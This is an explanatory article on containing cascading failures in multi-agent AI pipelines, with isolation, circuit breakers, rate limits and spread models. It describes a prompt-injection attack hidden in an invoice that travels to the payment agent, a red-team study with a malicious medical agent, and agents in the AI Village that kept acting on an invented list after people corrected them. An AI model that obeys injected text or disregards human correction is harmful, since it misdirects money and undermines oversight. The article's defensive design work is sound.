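# Containing cascading failures in multi-agent AI pipelines: isolation, circuit breakers and rate limits

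## What a cascading failure in an agent pipeline is

A cascading failure starts in one part of a system and then breaks parts that were working. In a power grid, for example, one line trips, its current moves to neighbouring lines, and those overload in turn. Large computer services can fail in a similar way. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running such services, defines the term as a failure that "grows over time as a result of positive feedback". Systems built from language models now have cascading failures too. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, included them among the ten entries in its first list for AI agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe these failures as false signals that run through automated pipelines with escalating impact.

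Google's definition is a little too narrow for language-model agents. A false bank account number can pass from the first agent to the last at a steady pace, with no feedback, and still cause a wrong payment. So for agents, a cascade is the spread of a seed fault to agents or systems that were working correctly. The seed fault is whatever went wrong first, whether an error, an overload or a malicious instruction.

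### Agents, handoffs and an invoice pipeline

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a database query or an email client, observes the result and plans again. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it has this loop. The loop makes failures harder to contain because an agent that meets an error tries something else, and nobody specified in advance what that would be.

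A pipeline is a set of agents in which one agent's output becomes another's input. The point where that happens is called a handoff. Many pipelines also have an orchestrator, which is an agent or an ordinary program that assigns work to the other agents and collects their results. Some agents can start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of a task.

Pipelines differ in how much information each agent passes to the next. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a minimal design in which each agent receives only its predecessor's text, with no source documents, no record of where a claim came from and no indication of how sure the predecessor was. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, report that in some customer-facing systems the first agent passes on the entire original context, sometimes in a fixed format, and often only one agent is active at a time, which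 leaves little room for misunderstanding. They also found that few organisations had deliberately connected agents at all, mainly excepting coding tools with teams of worker agents. The minimal design was therefore probably not yet common in business when they looked.

It is the version to study, though, because nothing in it blocks a cascade. Suppose a company receives 1,000 supplier invoices over a ten-hour working day, each for $2,000. Five agents process them in a fixed chain, so the pipeline doesn't need an orchestrator.

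| Agent | What it receives | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Emails and attached invoices | The invoice as plain text |
| Extractor | The plain text | Supplier, amount, invoice number, bank account |
| Matcher | Those four fields | The fields, with a verdict on whether they fit the order and the supplier's record |
| Approver | The fields and the verdict | An approval or a refusal |
| Payer | The approval | A payment order to the bank |

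All five use the same model provider and share one supplier database, which the Matcher can change as well as read. Apart from that database, each agent receives only what the previous one passes on. The pipeline processes an invoice every 36 seconds and pays out $200,000 an hour. A fault that misdirects every payment for half an hour would therefore affect 50 invoices and send $100,000 to the wrong place. That money is part of the fault's blast radius, which is everything a faulty agent can damage before someone or something stops it.

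Testing the five agents one at a time would not show whether the chain is safe. The Matcher may compare fields and the Approver may apply the company's rules, both flawlessly, but neither looks at the invoice. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), makes the general point that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

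### Load, wrong content and malicious instructions

Excess load, false statements and hostile instructions can all spread from a faulty agent to a healthy one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical case that includes all three. A small coordination flaw makes agents replan and hand vague subtasks to one another until the traffic strains the system. Some agents then partially fail and invent outputs, which downstream agents accept as true. In this degraded state, one agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which returns instructions that compromise a neighbouring agent and expose sensitive data. Real incidents may well combine the three too, but each spreads by its own mechanism, and a control that stops one can be useless against another.

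Load spreads through whatever the agents share. In the classic mechanism, described in Google's chapter, callers retry rejected requests and add to the overload. If a service can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100, it rejects 100. The callers send those 100 again a second later, on top of the normal traffic, so the service receives 10,200, then 10,300. More and more of its work goes into requests that will fail. Cutting traffic to 9,000, a level the service once handled easily, may not end the overload, because retries can sustain it.

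Agents can also trigger a cascade by replanning after a failure. Suppose each agent in the invoice pipeline normally makes six model calls per invoice, which comes to 50 a minute for the whole chain, and the company's account with the model provider allows 100 a minute. The supplier database slows down and the Matcher's lookups time out, so the Matcher replans, rewords its query and tries again. If it now makes 40 model calls per invoice and invoices keep arriving at the usual pace, the total reaches about 107 a minute, and the provider starts to refuse calls from the account. Every agent then stalls, including the Reader, which doesn't use the database. Limiting the database software to three retries would not have prevented this, because the extra calls come from the model's replanning rather than a retry loop in the code.

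Wrong content can spread through a pipeline without extra traffic. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines its smallest unit as an "atomic falsehood", a minimal claim that either contradicts the facts or is not supported by the agent's own source material. The claim spreads when another agent adopts it. A variable $X_i(t)$ equals 1 if agent $i$ has adopted the claim by round $t$ of the interaction and 0 if it has not, which makes it possible to estimate how fast the claim spreads.

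Suppose a long-standing supplier sends the invoice pipeline an invoice that lists two account numbers, its own and a courier firm's. The Extractor copies the courier's number, which has the right number of digits, into the correct field. The Matcher finds that it differs from the number in the supplier database, treats the invoice as more recent, and updates the database. The Approver compares the invoice with the database, which now match, and approves the payment, so the Payer sends $2,000 to the courier.

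The Approver's check was sensible, but it passed because the error had already reached the record the Approver checks against. The error is now in a shared database, outside the chain of handoffs, so if a later invoice from the supplier has no account number, the Payer will look one up there and pay the courier again.

Something similar happened in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public project in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. According to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name. Every agent that found the file then treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

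Malicious instructions usually enter through prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction. For example, an attacker sends the company an invoice containing an instruction to treat the supplier as already approved. The Reader copies the instruction into its output. The Reader cannot pay anybody, but its output goes to the agents between it and the Payer. If each of them passes the instruction on or acts on it, the attacker can use permissions that the Reader never had. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem. The logs will show an ordinary approval and payment under the agents' own credentials, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that such legitimate-looking records delay detection.

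This resembles wrong content, since bad text crosses a handoff in both cases. But whereas a misread account number is an accident, an attacker chooses this text deliberately and can reword it until it works, aim it at the agent with the most valuable permissions, and include a request to pass it on.

### Faults that stop a component and faults that give wrong answers

When the supplier database crashes, the Matcher's query returns an error code or times out. A few lines of ordinary software can count these failures and act once there have been, say, five in a minute. When the Extractor picks the wrong account number, there is no error to count, because the output is fluent, complete and correctly formatted. A dashboard of error rates would show no problem while the pipeline was paying the courier.

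Agents sometimes fail in ways that can be counted, such as returning text that the next program cannot parse or stopping halfway through. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) separates these failures from "false assurance", in which the output reads well but is wrongly reassuring, and from cases in which the system detected a problem but did not recover. Combining all three into one failure score would hide the distinction that matters most when deciding where to place a control.

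Distributed computing has had terms for this distinction for decades. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) describes two classes of fault. When a fail-stop component fails, it first enters a state that lets other components detect the failure, and then stops. A component with a Byzantine fault can do anything, including behave maliciously and collude with other faulty components. The name goes back to *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined an army whose generals must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them send different messages to different generals. They noted that ordinary engineering often assumes that a computer "may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly".

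*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) calls a failure Byzantine only when different users of the system see different results. Every agent that reads the courier's account number sees the same value, so under this definition the error is a consistent "content failure", and an unsignalled one because no warning accompanies it. Schneider's broader definition of "Byzantine" does cover it. "Wrong-output fault" is a plainer name that avoids the disagreement.

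Schneider advised that life-critical systems should tolerate Byzantine faults, but that assuming fail-stop is enough for most applications. Paying invoices is not life-critical, so an engineer following this rule would have assumed fail-stop and been right. That assumption no longer holds when the pipeline includes a language model, because giving incorrect answers is one of the ordinary ways such models fail.

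Tolerating wrong output also requires more copies of a component. In Schneider's analysis, surviving $t$ faults of the stopping kind takes $t+1$ copies, since any copy that still answers is correct. Surviving $t$ Byzantine faults takes $2t+1$, so that the correct copies always form a majority. For one fault, that means three copies instead of two. Even then, the copies must fail independently and, when healthy, give identical output for identical input. Three Extractors on the same model may all misread the same confusing invoice, and three correct ones may phrase a free-text answer in three ways. Voting among agents can still help, but Schneider's guarantee does not apply.

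The other option is to turn a wrong output into an error that software can count. A check at the handoff can compare the extracted account number with an independent record and raise an error when they differ. Like any detector, this check can raise a false alarm or miss a real fault (Avižienis et al.). The accuracy of the check therefore limits any automatic control on wrong content that depends on it.

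### What isolation, circuit breakers and rate limits were made for

Isolation means setting boundaries on what one agent can read, change, use up or send to another. Engineers developed it to protect against both faulty and hostile neighbours. Schneider relies on the physical and electrical separation of processors to keep their failures independent, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends segmentation to limit the damage from an agent that misbehaves, whether by accident or through an attack. Of the three kinds of spread, isolation addresses load and malicious instructions, but only partly addresses wrong content. If the Matcher had its own quota with the model provider, its replanning would not have stalled the Reader. Without permission to change the supplier database, the Matcher could not have made the courier's number permanent, but no boundary can close the handoff between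 agents, and the first $2,000 would still have gone out through it.

A circuit breaker automatically stops traffic across a connection when a measured signal, the trip signal, passes a threshold. Software engineers devised it to protect overloaded services. After a run of errors or timeouts, callers stop sending requests so the service can recover, then try again. A breaker between the Matcher and the database would protect the database in this way. But a breaker that counts errors between the Extractor and the Matcher would let the courier's account number through, because the number causes no error there.

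A rate limit is a ceiling on how many actions, calls or tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a system allows in a given period. It too guards against overload, including overload that someone causes on purpose; Google's chapter mentions denial-of-service attacks and abusive clients. The same chapter cautions that a rate limit often ignores the service's overall health and so may not stop a collapse that has already begun. A rate limit also does not detect wrong content. Misdirected payments leave at the same pace as good ones, so a limit of 120 payments an hour would never act on a pipeline that sends its usual 100 to the wrong accounts. If a hijacked Approver began to approve everything it received, the limit would hold the loss to $240,000 an hour, provided that each payment stayed at $2,000. If the attacker can also change the amounts, the system needs a cap, which is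 a ceiling on the total money that a task may spend.

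## Estimating how far a fault will spread

The value of a control depends on how far a fault would spread without it. A rough estimate of that spread requires a map of the pipeline and guesses at how often errors start and how often each handoff passes them on. Researchers have modelled the process mathematically and planted errors in working agent systems to see where they ended up. Their results conflict, probably in part because only some experiments gave later agents a fair chance to notice the error.

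### Drawing the pipeline as a graph

The map is a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each agent is a node, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first agent's output can enter the second agent's input. Logs of what each agent received are a better source for the arrows than the design document. For example, the MetaGPT framework arranges agents in a sequence, like the departments of a software company, but *From Spark to Fire* notes that later agents read documents from several earlier stages. The graph therefore has more arrows than the sequence suggests.

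The invoice pipeline becomes five nodes in a row, connected by four arrows. The supplier database also needs a node, because the Matcher writes to it and the Matcher, Approver and Payer read it. This adds a loop between the Matcher and the database.

### A model of how a false claim spreads

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues follow a single false claim through such a graph by tracking $s_i(t)$, the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim by round $t$. Two numbers determine how this probability changes. Transmission, $\beta$, is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim causes a given downstream agent to adopt it within one round. Recovery, $\delta$, is the chance that an agent drops the claim within one round by checking a source, correcting itself or forgetting.

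Take an agent $i$ that reads the output of several others. Upstream agent $j$ has adopted the claim with probability $s_j(t)$, so it passes the claim to $i$ with probability $\beta s_j(t)$ and fails to with probability $1-\beta s_j(t)$. If the upstream agents act independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of those terms. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$f_i(t) = 1-\prod_{j \to i}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr).$$

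An agent's chance of adopting a claim rises quickly with the number of adopters it reads. With $\beta = 0.37$, the chance in a given round is 37% if it reads one adopter and 84% if it reads four.

The update rule combines agents that keep the claim with agents that newly pick it up:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\,f_i(t).$$

At the start, hardly any agent has adopted the claim and every $s_i$ is small, so $1-s_i(t)$ is close to 1 and $f_i(t)$ is close to $\beta$ times the sum of the upstream probabilities. The arrows can be written as a matrix $A$, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an arrow runs from $j$ to $i$, and a 0 otherwise. Each round then approximately multiplies the list of probabilities by $(1-\delta)I+\beta A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

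When the same matrix multiplies a list again and again, the growth rate eventually depends on the matrix's largest eigenvalue. For $A$, the size of that eigenvalue is the spectral radius, $\rho(A)$. The claim's probability therefore grows by a factor of about $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$ per round, which is more than 1 when

$$\beta\rho(A) > \delta.$$

In other words, an error takes off if agents pass it on faster than they drop it.

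### Stars, meshes and the one-way chain

Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta$ and $\delta$ from experiments with five agents, five rounds and 20 trials for each layout. In the two-way star, a central agent (the hub) exchanges messages with four workers. If the hub starts at 2 and each worker at 1, and each agent then takes the sum of the values flowing into it, the hub goes to 4 and each worker to 2. Every value doubles, so $\rho = 2$. In a full mesh, every agent reads the other four, so if all start at 1, all go to 4, and $\rho = 4$.

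| Layout | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | $\rho(A)$ | $\beta\rho(A)$ | Agents reached after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

In both the star and the mesh, $\beta\rho$ far exceeds $\delta$. Early on, the error multiplies by about 2.3 per round in the star and 2.5 in the mesh. The mesh has many more arrows, but each one transmits less, so the two growth rates are close.

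The chain's spectral radius is zero, so the condition predicts that an error will die out, but the error reached 92% of the agents even though the appendix defines the chain with forward links only. The shortcut fails here because an eigenvalue describes growth over many rounds. An error in a one-way chain can't grow for long, since it never returns to an agent it has left, but it can reach the end of this chain in four steps. The full update rule avoids this problem and fits the chain closely.

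A graph of this kind has a spectral radius above zero only if it contains a loop, and then the radius is at least 1. In every fit that Xie and colleagues report for undefended systems, $\beta$ is larger than $\delta$. With such values, the condition holds for any graph with a loop and fails for any graph without one, so an engineer learns little more from it than from checking the graph for loops. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

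A quick check for loops is still worthwhile. The invoice pipeline has no loop if its database is left out of the graph. Adding the database as a sixth node creates a loop between it and the Matcher, which raises $\rho$ to 1, and an error can then remain in the system after the invoice that introduced it has been processed.

### Multiplying along the invoice pipeline

For a single pass through a one-way chain, it is enough to multiply the chances that a fault survives each handoff. Suppose a seed fault in the Reader has a 0.92 chance of surviving each of the four handoffs to the Payer. The chance that it reaches the Payer is $0.92^4$, or about 72%. If the Reader misreads one invoice in a hundred, there are ten seed faults a day, and about seven end in a wrong payment, at a cost of roughly $14,000. The estimate is sensitive to the chance of surviving each handoff, since 0.8 gives 41% and 0.98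 gives 92%.

The 0.92 is only an illustration. Xie and colleagues chose $\beta$ and $\delta$ together so that the model matched the share of all agents that had adopted the error, and did not measure individual handoffs. The error was a random codeword, so the fit reflects how reliably agents copied a meaningless string. Agents may accept a wrong account number more or less readily.

Treating $\beta$ as the chance that a fault passes one handoff can greatly underestimate how far it spreads. In their fits to simulated attacks, $\beta$ was 0.59 for MetaGPT, which has four agents and so three handoffs. A 59% chance at each handoff would let 21% of attacks reach the final product, but 94% did. Later agents read several earlier documents, which probably gave them more than one chance to pick up the claim.

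Even a rough estimate helps compare controls. Suppose the company can add either four weak checks, one on each handoff, each stopping half of the faults that reach it, or one strong check that stops 90%. The table shows how many of the Reader's faults would get through.

| Checks | Reach the Matcher | Reach the Payer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 72% |
| Four, each stopping half | 21% | 4% |
| One before the Matcher, stopping 90% | 8% | 7% |
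| One before the Payer, stopping 90% | 85% | 7% |

The four weak checks are better than one strong check if we count only wrong payments. But the Matcher can write to the supplier database, and a fault that reaches the database may cause more wrong payments later. A strong check just before the Matcher protects the database better than the four weak checks do, while the same check just before the Payer doesn't protect it at all.

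The 4% estimate also depends on the four checks failing independently, with each one stopping half of the faults that the earlier ones missed. Checks that compare the same fields with the same database, or that run on the same model, will tend to miss the same faults. In the worst case, the last three checks stop no additional faults, and 36% of faults reach the Payer. Even a modest overlap can make the four checks worse than the single strong check. If one fault in ten is of a kind that all four checks always miss, and each check still stops half of all faults on average, about 10% get through, which is more than with the single strong check.

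The 72% figure has a similar weakness. An error that looks right at the first handoff probably looks right at the next one too, which would make the true figure higher.

### What happened when researchers planted errors

Xie and colleagues also measured spread in six open-source frameworks, running teams of three or four agents in each. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, then counted the agents that repeated it or relied on it. In five of the frameworks every agent eventually adopted it, and in the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. The teams included agents assigned to review the others' work, but they did not reliably stop the spread.

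The layout mainly changed how fast the error spread. In chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In stars, it spread quickly to the workers once the hub had adopted it, and in meshes it reached nearly every agent within three messages.

These figures describe what happens after the first agent has accepted the error. The researchers had put the notice in the entry agent's system instructions, which a developer writes and which models generally treat as more authoritative than other text. In separate runs, they put a false claim in an ordinary message instead. When they stated the claim plainly, it rarely reached the final product, except on one set of tasks in MetaGPT, where it did in 47% of runs. When they reworded it to sound like company policy, it reached the final product in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

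How far an error spreads depends heavily on how convincing it is. The error in the invoice pipeline could spread far even without an attacker, because the courier's account number looked exactly like a correct one.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In the two star frameworks, an error that started at the hub reached every agent. When it started at a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, since a worker's error has to pass through the hub to reach other agents. The model does not capture this difference well because it uses the same $\beta$ for every arrow. With $\beta = 0.67$ in both directions, a worker's error would soon reach the hub and then every other agent. The measured gap suggests that hubs seldom accepted errors from workers, while workers nearly always accepted them from the hub. If an engineer can add only one good check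 to a star, the best place for it is therefore the hub's output.

Xie and colleagues also varied when they intervened to correct the error. They counted "polluted rounds", a measure of how much faulty material had accumulated by then. The count was 1.0 when they intervened at the second step, 2.9 at the fourth and 3.9 at the sixth. It would rise with delay in almost any system, and it does not measure how much work the correction took or whether it lasted. It is plausible, though, that later agents build on earlier documents, so a late correction has to contradict a set of documents that agree with one another.

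### When later agents repair errors

In other experiments, later agents repaired a good deal of what earlier agents got wrong. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on general topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into claims and scored the answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported content. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the last.

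The study also tracked individual false claims from one agent to the next. The receiving agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, left 21% unchanged and made 7% worse. Most of the rest disappeared from the text. Some true statements disappeared too, which may be why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the three-agent chains.

Part of this improvement may come from the choice of models. GPT-5.3's average score over all its answers matches the average for first place in the chain, and LLaMA-3-70B's matches the average for third place. This implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA always went last, so LLaMA may just make fewer unsupported claims in any position. Jamshidi and colleagues separately compared different orders, and GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 in last place, well below its 0.42 in first place, so some of the repair is probably real.

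Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested a three-agent pipeline on 673 multiple-choice questions, which make errors easy to trace. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the question after seeing that proposal, and a critic reviewed the result. Later agents changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only 0.25% to 1.9% of cases, depending on the model and role.

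How many of the planner's errors the executor and critic repaired depended on which models played those two roles. On one set of exam questions, GPT-4o as planner got about 40% wrong. When GPT-4o also played the executor and critic, 23% of the final answers were wrong, so in effect more than half of the planner's errors survived. When Claude and Gemini took those roles, only 9% were wrong.

Barrak also compared plain handoffs with structured ones, in which the system validates each output and passes it on in a fixed format. The structured version was more accurate in 17 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in five. Accuracy rose most, from 61% to 98%, on programming questions with Claude in all three roles.

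The handoff does not account for all of that. In the structured chains that Claude began, 96% of its first answers to those questions were correct before any handoff, compared with 54% when it answered the same questions alone. The difference probably comes from how the structured version put the question to the first agent or recorded its answer. Structured chains also cost two to three times as much as a single model and took roughly eight to ten times as long.

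Agents repaired much more in the two later studies than in the experiments of Xie and colleagues because every agent saw the original question and could often answer it from its own knowledge. In the Xie experiments, general knowledge could not tell an agent whether a project had changed its data source. The invoice pipeline is much closer to those experiments, since a model's general knowledge does not include a supplier's account number and neither the Matcher nor the Approver sees the invoice. Its operator should expect little spontaneous repair unless later agents get the original document or some other independent record.

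### How often faults start, and where

An estimate of spread also needs the rate of seed faults, which the invoice example assumed to be one in a hundred. The best-known counts of failures come from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It sorts failures from seven agent frameworks into 14 types under three headings. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of just over 200 recorded runs, 42% of failures were specification problems, such as unclear tasks or roles, 37% were misalignment between agents, and 21% were failures to verify the result.

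The exact percentages deserve little weight. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a larger MAST collection of 1,642 runs, labelled by a language model, and *Maat* (2026) omits the frequencies of individual failure types because the latest revision changed them. The percentages are also shares of failures, not failure rates, so they cannot replace the assumed rate of one in a hundred. A company has to get that rate from its own records.

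The shares can suggest where to look, since more than a third of the failures arose between agents. That proportion may not fully apply to the invoice pipeline. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the MAST systems shared an orchestrator and a workspace, and that some of the failure types, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context.

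### Do decentralised layouts absorb errors or spread them?

In the mesh experiments of Xie and colleagues, where no agent was in charge, an error reached everyone almost at once. Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *MedSentry*. They had five GPT-4o agents discuss hazardous medical requests as a team of specialists, and replaced one specialist with a malicious agent that invented evidence and claimed that all its colleagues agreed. Another model then scored the safety of the result. The score fell by 2.7% in the decentralised team, 3.6% in a team with a leader, 4.5% in a layered team and 9.6% in a team that shared a pool of messages.

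Longer discussions widened the gap. After three rounds the team with a leader had lost nearly 19%, while the decentralised team was still down by only 2% to 3%. The decentralised team used almost twice as many tokens.

Some of the conflict is over terminology. In the two mesh frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, AutoGen and CAMEL, all agents read and add to one shared conversation. This is much more like the shared pool in *MedSentry*, which did worst, than its decentralised team, in which agents had separate channels to one another. On this reading, both groups found that an error is dangerous in a shared record. But Xie and colleagues also ran a full mesh with separate links between every pair of agents, and the codeword still reached 98% of the agents, so terminology cannot explain all of the conflict.

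The two groups also measured different things. Xie and colleagues counted agents that took up a particular claim. Chen and colleagues averaged a safety score over whole discussions, and a false claim can spread widely without changing such an average much. For example, in their case study, a patient asks how long to wait between two drugs that are dangerous together, and the malicious agent in the decentralised team gives a wait of hours when the correct answer is more than a week. The other specialists mostly go along with it and the team settles on a range of hours, so the error had spread by Xie and colleagues' measure.

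A third difference is whether the other agents could have recognised the fault. Medical specialists can often recognise bad advice, but an agent given a codeword has no grounds for rejecting it. Several independent readers help only if some of them have grounds for disagreeing and the group listens to them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised one another's forecasts and talked a correct minority out of its view. In another case, later agents in a sequential pipeline committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance.

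So a label such as "decentralised" is a poor guide to how far a fault will spread. It is more useful to ask, for each arrow on the map, what the receiving agent could check the message against.

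## Separating agents, permissions and shared resources

Faults spread between agents through the resources they share, such as a database, a password or an account with a model provider, as well as through what they deliberately send one another. Design diagrams show these exchanges but often omit the shared resources, so engineers have to find those resources before they can use isolation boundaries to stop faults from spreading through them.

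### Listing what the agents share

A simple table is enough to start mapping which resources agents share. It has a row for each resource and a column for each agent, and each cell records whether the agent can read the resource, change it or use it up. A fault could spread between agents through any resource whose row has entries for two or more of them. The entries should come from the permissions that the systems enforce, because a design document won't show a reused password.

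The engineer then decides whether to split each shared item, make it read-only or accept the risk. Splitting it, so that each agent has its own copy or allowance, stops failures from spreading through it. Making it read-only stops agents from writing mistakes into it, but they can still overload it with queries or leak what they read. Accepting the risk is reasonable if either change would cost more than the damage it would prevent, as long as someone records the reason and what will limit the damage instead.

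The usual starting point for credentials and tools is least privilege, giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. The Australian Cyber Security Centre illustrates the danger of broader access with a hypothetical procurement agent. To avoid friction, a company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The Centre recommends giving every agent a separate identity with its own keys, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed. It also recommends checking authorisation at every request, since an attacker can exploit a permission that was valid at start-up but should have lapsed.

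Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent delegating a task pass on only the authority that task needs. Otherwise each new sub-agent inherits all of its parent's authority.

Agents that run code or open attachments need a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files and networks the code can reach. The sandbox should block outgoing connections by default, except to named destinations.

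Working context is the text a model reads when it produces an answer. If an agent handles two suppliers' invoices in one context, an instruction hidden in the first can affect how it handles the second. Telling the agent to keep them apart is a weak safeguard. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting-summary tasks despite explicit instructions to protect it. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate context for each task and each person or organisation the agent serves. Long-term memory, the notes an agent keeps between tasks, can undo that separation by carrying text from one context into another.

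### Bulkheads, cells and shuffle sharding

Engineers have divided up shared computing resources for decades. Nygard (2007), in *Release It!*, a book about keeping software running in production, borrowed the term "bulkhead" from the walls that divide a ship's hull into watertight compartments. In software, a bulkhead is a separate pool of a resource. For example, a program has a limited number of threads, each of which can handle one request at a time. Requests to a slow database can occupy all the threads and stall the whole program. Restricting those requests to their own pool of ten threads lets the rest of the program keep running. In a later talk, Nygard applied the pattern to processors within a server and to groups of servers reserved for priority clients.

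The same applies to agents. When the slow database led the Matcher to replan, its model calls rose from ten to about 67 a minute and pushed the invoice pipeline past its limit of 100. If each agent had a quota of 20 calls a minute, the provider or a gateway in front of it would refuse only the Matcher's extra calls. The Reader and Extractor could keep working, although invoices would accumulate as they wait for the Matcher.

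A system can also be divided into cells. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes each cell as an independent replica of the whole system, with a routing layer that sends each client to its assigned cell. The company could run four invoice pipelines, each with a quarter of the suppliers and its own part of the supplier database. A fault that misdirected every payment in one cell for half an hour would then cost about $25,000 instead of $100,000. Unlike separate quotas, cells also limit the spread of wrong content, because a false record in one cell's database can't mislead agents in another.

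Cells do not help if the fault is in something every cell has, such as a badly worded prompt or a flaw in the model. AWS lists failed software updates among the faults that cells can contain, but that works only if updates go out to one cell at a time.

Shuffle sharding assigns each client a small set of workers that can partly overlap with other clients' sets. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains the method using an example with eight workers, which could be servers, queues or databases. Suppose the invoice company runs eight copies of the Reader for 280 suppliers, and one supplier sends a file that crashes any copy that opens it. If any copy can take any invoice, retries will send the file from one copy to the next until all eight have crashed.

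Dividing the copies into four fixed pairs, with 70 suppliers each, limits the damage to one pair and its 70 suppliers. But eight copies can form many more pairs than four:

$$\binom{8}{2} = \frac{8 \times 7}{2} = 28.$$

If the company spreads its suppliers evenly over all 28 pairs, each pair serves ten. The bad file still crashes two copies, but only the ten suppliers assigned to that pair lose service. Another 12 pairs include one crashed copy and one healthy copy, so their 120 suppliers can continue if the system retries on the healthy one. The other 15 pairs, with 150 suppliers, still have both copies. Each of the six surviving copies must handle about 29% more work, so the company needs some spare capacity.

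The number of possible server combinations grows quickly with scale. Amazon's Route 53 service, which translates website names into network addresses, assigns each customer's domain to four of 2,048 virtual servers. That allows about 730 billion combinations, enough to give every domain a different one.

Shuffle sharding suits agents only when the fault is visible, because a crash triggers a retry on another copy but a misread invoice does not. If an agent is hijacked, shuffle sharding can increase the damage. Suppose a malicious invoice leaves an instruction in the long-term memory of both copies that handle it. With fixed pairs, those copies serve a quarter of the suppliers. With shuffle sharding, 13 of the 28 possible pairs include at least one of them, so the instruction could affect 46% of suppliers. Copies that share work this way should therefore start each invoice with no memory of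 earlier ones. They also need separate quotas, or two runaway copies could use up the allowance of all eight.

### Boundaries for the invoice pipeline

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends separating duties among roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. In the invoice pipeline, the main boundary is between the agent that reads text from strangers and the agent that moves money.

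| Shared item | Decision | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and tools | Split | Only the Reader receives email, and only the Payer can order payments |
| Code execution and network | Split | The Reader opens attachments in a sandbox with no route to the bank or the database |
| Working context | Split | Every agent starts each invoice with an empty context |
| Long-term memory | Remove | No agent keeps notes between invoices |
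| Supplier database | Read-only | Only staff outside the pipeline can change bank details |
| Log files | Remove access | Ordinary software records what the agents do, and they cannot edit it |
| Model-provider quota | Split | Each agent gets 20 calls a minute |
| Underlying model | Accept in part | The company adds a second model only where a shared error would be costly |

The Payer receives only a supplier number, an amount and a reference number that the pipeline generated, never text from an email. The account number doesn't pass through the agents either. Reid and colleagues describe a technique in which agents handle placeholders and a trusted program substitutes the real values after checking permissions. Here, that program would look up the supplier's account number in the database and put it in the payment order.

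These boundaries would have stopped the courier from receiving the supplier's money. The Extractor could still have copied the wrong account number, but the Matcher could not have written it into the database, so any payment would have gone to the account on record.

They do much less for the other fields. The amount still comes from the invoice, so a misread or malicious figure can pass down the whole chain unless something checks it. Staff who can change bank details also become a more attractive target for fraud, so the company has to protect the process for changing them too.

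Reid and colleagues also suggest considering whether a task needs an agent. The Payer now only copies three values into a form, which an ordinary program can do without the risk of following a hidden instruction.

### What separation costs

The pipeline can no longer process a genuine change of bank account on its own. If ten invoices a day mention a new account and a clerk needs 15 minutes to confirm each by phone, the calls add two and a half hours of work a day, and some suppliers will get their money late.

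Fixed quotas waste capacity. In normal operation the five agents use only half of the company's 100 calls a minute, but a Matcher limited to 20 can't use the spare calls when it has a difficult batch of invoices. Separate contexts also duplicate work. If the Matcher and the Approver both need a 3,000-token supply contract, the pipeline has to process at least 3 million extra tokens a day.

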